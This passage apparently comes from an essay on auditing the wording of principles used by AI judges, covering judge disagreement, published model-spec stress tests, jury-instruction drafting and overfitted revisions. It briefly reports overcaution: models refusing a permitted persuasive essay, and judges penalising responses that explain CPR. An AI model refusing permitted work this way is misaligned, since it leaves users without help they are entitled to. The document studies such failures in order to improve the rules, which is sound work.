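A wording that is safe with one AI judge may not be safe with another. In every pair of judges that Weng and colleagues compared, fewer than 20 percent of the cases that flipped for either judge flipped for both. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), which used OpenAI models to find mistakes in the work of AI agents, reports that two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than either did with the older GPT-5.5 or o3. Agreement between closely related models therefore overstates their reliability, so the second judge in an audit should come from a different company.

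In the invented audit, the second judge rarely flips, but it chooses Response A in most emergencies, while the first usually chooses B. The second judge apparently interprets "cause" narrowly, counting the broken ribs against B but not the father's death against A. Three people then label the emergencies, and a majority favors B in 26 of 30.

When people and an AI judge disagree, the fault may lie in the rubric, the judge's reading of it or the human label. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checked its grading rubrics against responses that people had labeled compliant or noncompliant. Reviewers decided which of the three was at fault for each mismatch. A developer needs the same diagnosis before changing a principle, because rewriting a sound principle to match a careless label would make it worse.

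The table shows what the main patterns of results would suggest.

| Result | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Few excess flips, the opposite version reverses nearly every choice, and people agree | The judge applies the principle as intended | Keep |
| Excess flips, mostly in one direction | The wording shifts a threshold | Revise to state the threshold |
| Few excess flips, but the opposite version reverses few choices | The judge largely ignores the principle | Revise, or use another judge |
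| Each judge is stable, but they disagree with each other | They read a general term differently | Define the term |
| Judges agree with each other but not with people | The words may not match the drafters' intention | Review the cases, then revise |
| Flips or disagreements cluster in one kind of case | One sentence covers two different problems | Split |

The invented principle belongs in the last row. The developer could keep it for ordinary cases and add a second one for emergencies: "If someone's life is in danger, choose the response that gives that person the better chance of survival." This changes the policy, so the drafters have to approve it, and the new pair needs its own audit.

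### Published tests of real documents

Researchers have tested several real principle documents, though mostly by checking how models behave under them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, conducted with Anthropic. The team generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving honest business advice, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. An AI model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. The twelve models' scores differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

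The researchers then had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models failed on 9.7 percent of the requests that had divided them most, compared with 0.7 percent of those that had divided them least. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of faults in the document, since five different answers ought to include at least one acceptable one. This inference is reasonable for many requests, but the models may also share a weakness. All five, for example, refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to the paper, the Model Spec includes a similar example in which the model should comply, so the fault there seems to lie with the models.

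The judges' disagreements are more direct evidence about wording. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of 5,000 answers, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the omissions acceptable because the answer contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the same answer violated the factual accuracy requirement. A drafter could settle this by stating whether accuracy covers deliberate omissions.

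*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a company's models follow its published rules when one of its own models is the judge. The study used 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tested 16 models. The average score was 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google.

Ahmed and colleagues' most useful finding is a real case of the chest compressions problem. In its statement on preventing imminent harm, OpenAI told models to avoid advice that could injure someone if wrong, and to offer disclaimers and generic advice. Judges marked responses as noncompliant for explaining CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the judges for following the narrow language over the spirit of the statement, but the judges arguably applied the statement as written.

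*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined existing preference labels. The researchers had GPT-4o apply 21 principles separately to pairs of responses from two public datasets. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs. On the rest, either no principle favored a response, or at least one did and none favored the other response. The researchers call the second case consensus. Human annotators went against the consensus in 28.9 percent of these cases in Anthropic's dataset, and in 14 to 20 percent in the other, depending on what they had been asked to judge.

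The researchers overstate their case when they call these human choices arbitrary. A single principle is enough for a consensus if the other twenty give no guidance. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind its labels, so annotators may have had good reasons that the tested principles don't cover. GPT-4o made such choices less than 1 percent of the time, but it also defined the consensus, so its low rate mainly shows that it agrees with itself. The method is still useful in an audit because it identifies cases where a set of principles gives conflicting guidance or none.

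In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda broke Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. The violation rate on Anthropic's rules in long adversarial conversations fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In *BMMS* (2026), Rhodes and Singer extracted obligations from eleven documents, including financial regulations, and wrote four prompts, one of them adversarial, for each rule they tested. The table compares results for GPT-4o under the Model Spec.

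| Test | Prompts | Measure | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Long adversarial conversations and single questions | Violation rate | 11.7% |
| Guo and Wolfe | Short everyday conversations | Responses scored below 6 out of 7 | 28% |
| Rhodes and Singer | Four prompts of increasing difficulty per rule | Strict rules failed | 70.7% |

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules, nearly all from AI companies' documents, that they could have tested only by asking for prohibited content. Models follow such rules most reliably, so omitting them lowered the measured compliance. But someone who saw only one row of the table would badly misjudge how well GPT-4o follows the document. Comparisons within a single test are safer. When Rhodes and Singer had two other AI judges score the same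 responses, one model's score changed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

None of these tests rewords a principle and counts how many judgments change. Rhodes and Singer designed a test that restates each rule three times but have not yet run it. The existing prompt collections would also be too small. SpecEval has 20 prompts per statement, so if rewording changed 7 percent of judgments, only one or two would change per statement. OpenAI's collection has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause.

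In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts in the text of the Model Spec itself. They extracted 405 rules and had Claude Opus 5 search for pairs of rules with equal authority that no single response could satisfy. To report a conflict, Claude had to describe a concrete situation where it arose and explain why nothing else in the document resolved it. Claude reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" because a program will process the output. One rule tells the model to add no comments, and another tells it to point out false premises.

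Xie and colleagues point out that tests of behavior can miss conflicts between rules, because models that all resolve a conflict in the same way show no disagreement. Their own method finds such conflicts, though it is unknown how many it missed, and it does not detect individual rules that judges misread. Checking the whole document cost about $56, so the method is a cheap first step before an audit of wording.

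### How courts check their wording

Courts rely on drafting committees and appeals to refine jury instructions. California's reform of its instructions was unusually thorough. In 1997 its Judicial Council appointed a task force of judges, lawyers and members of the public to rewrite them in plain English. The council invited public comment on the drafts and adopted new civil instructions in 2003 and criminal ones in 2005. Standing committees have since revised them, for example when appellate decisions changed the law.

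Even this process can change the meaning of a criterion. The old civil instruction defined a preponderance of the evidence as evidence with more convincing force than the evidence against it. Under the new one, jurors decide whether a claim is more likely to be true than not. Suppose they think the plaintiff's account has a 40 percent chance of being true, the defendant's account 30 percent, and a third explanation 30 percent. The plaintiff could win under a literal reading of the old wording but should lose under the new one. The new version probably states the law better, but committee members could easily miss the difference in ordinary cases, where both wordings give the same result. An audit could include cases where the results differ.

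Appeals test wording only after it has been used, and only if someone objects. The court usually considers only the instruction the jury heard, so it doesn't learn how the same jury would have decided under another. But appeals have two advantages over a developer's audit. The challenger has a strong motive to find faults in the wording, and the court publishes reasons that bind later judges. He et al. describe further safeguards, such as the doctrine that lets courts strike down laws too vague to guide behavior. Under another convention, when a legislature adopts two truly contradictory provisions at the same time, neither takes effect. That would work poorly for the translation conflict, because developers and users need both rules in other situations.

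A developer could imitate part of the appeals process by having people who did not write the principles argue against them, and by recording the reasons for the decision in each disputed case. Later drafters would then know how a phrase was meant to be read.

### Stable mistakes and overfitted principles

An AI judge can pass every test of stability and still be wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a judge gets a perfect score in JudgeSense if it makes the same mistake on every item under both wordings. They intended this because they treat correctness as a separate question.

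Instability limits how accurate a judge can be. If a judge gives opposite answers on 7 percent of cases under two equivalent wordings, and each case has one right answer, it must be wrong under one of the wordings in each of those cases. Its average error rate across the two wordings is therefore at least 3.5 percent. But a judge with a flip rate of zero can still have any error rate, so an audit needs the comparison with human judgments even when the flip rate is low.

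A simple majority of annotators is not a reliable answer key. Berlin and Swanda gave the same long definitions to people and AI models. On nonviolent crime, three people were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. Where the human and AI majorities differed, the people had often chosen a neighboring category or reacted to alarming words instead of applying the definition. The models could still be wrong when they all agreed. The people who wrote the principle should decide the disputed cases and give their reasons.

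The other main objection is that a developer who keeps revising a principle until it passes may fit it to the audit's cases. A rewriting program by He and colleagues did this when it produced a rule requiring a song or rhyme. The standard reply is to revise on one set of cases and test on another. Berlin and Swanda refined their definitions on customer data and other collections, then measured disagreement on two public datasets they had not used for revision. Clifford and colleagues also kept the examples they used to rewrite principles separate from their test data.

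This works only if the developer rarely looks at the second set. Suppose ten revisions make no real difference, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking like an improvement on the test cases. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. The test cases also come from the model before training. Once training has changed the model's responses, the AI judge will compare pairs unlike any in the audit. The developer should therefore repeat the test on new pairs during training.
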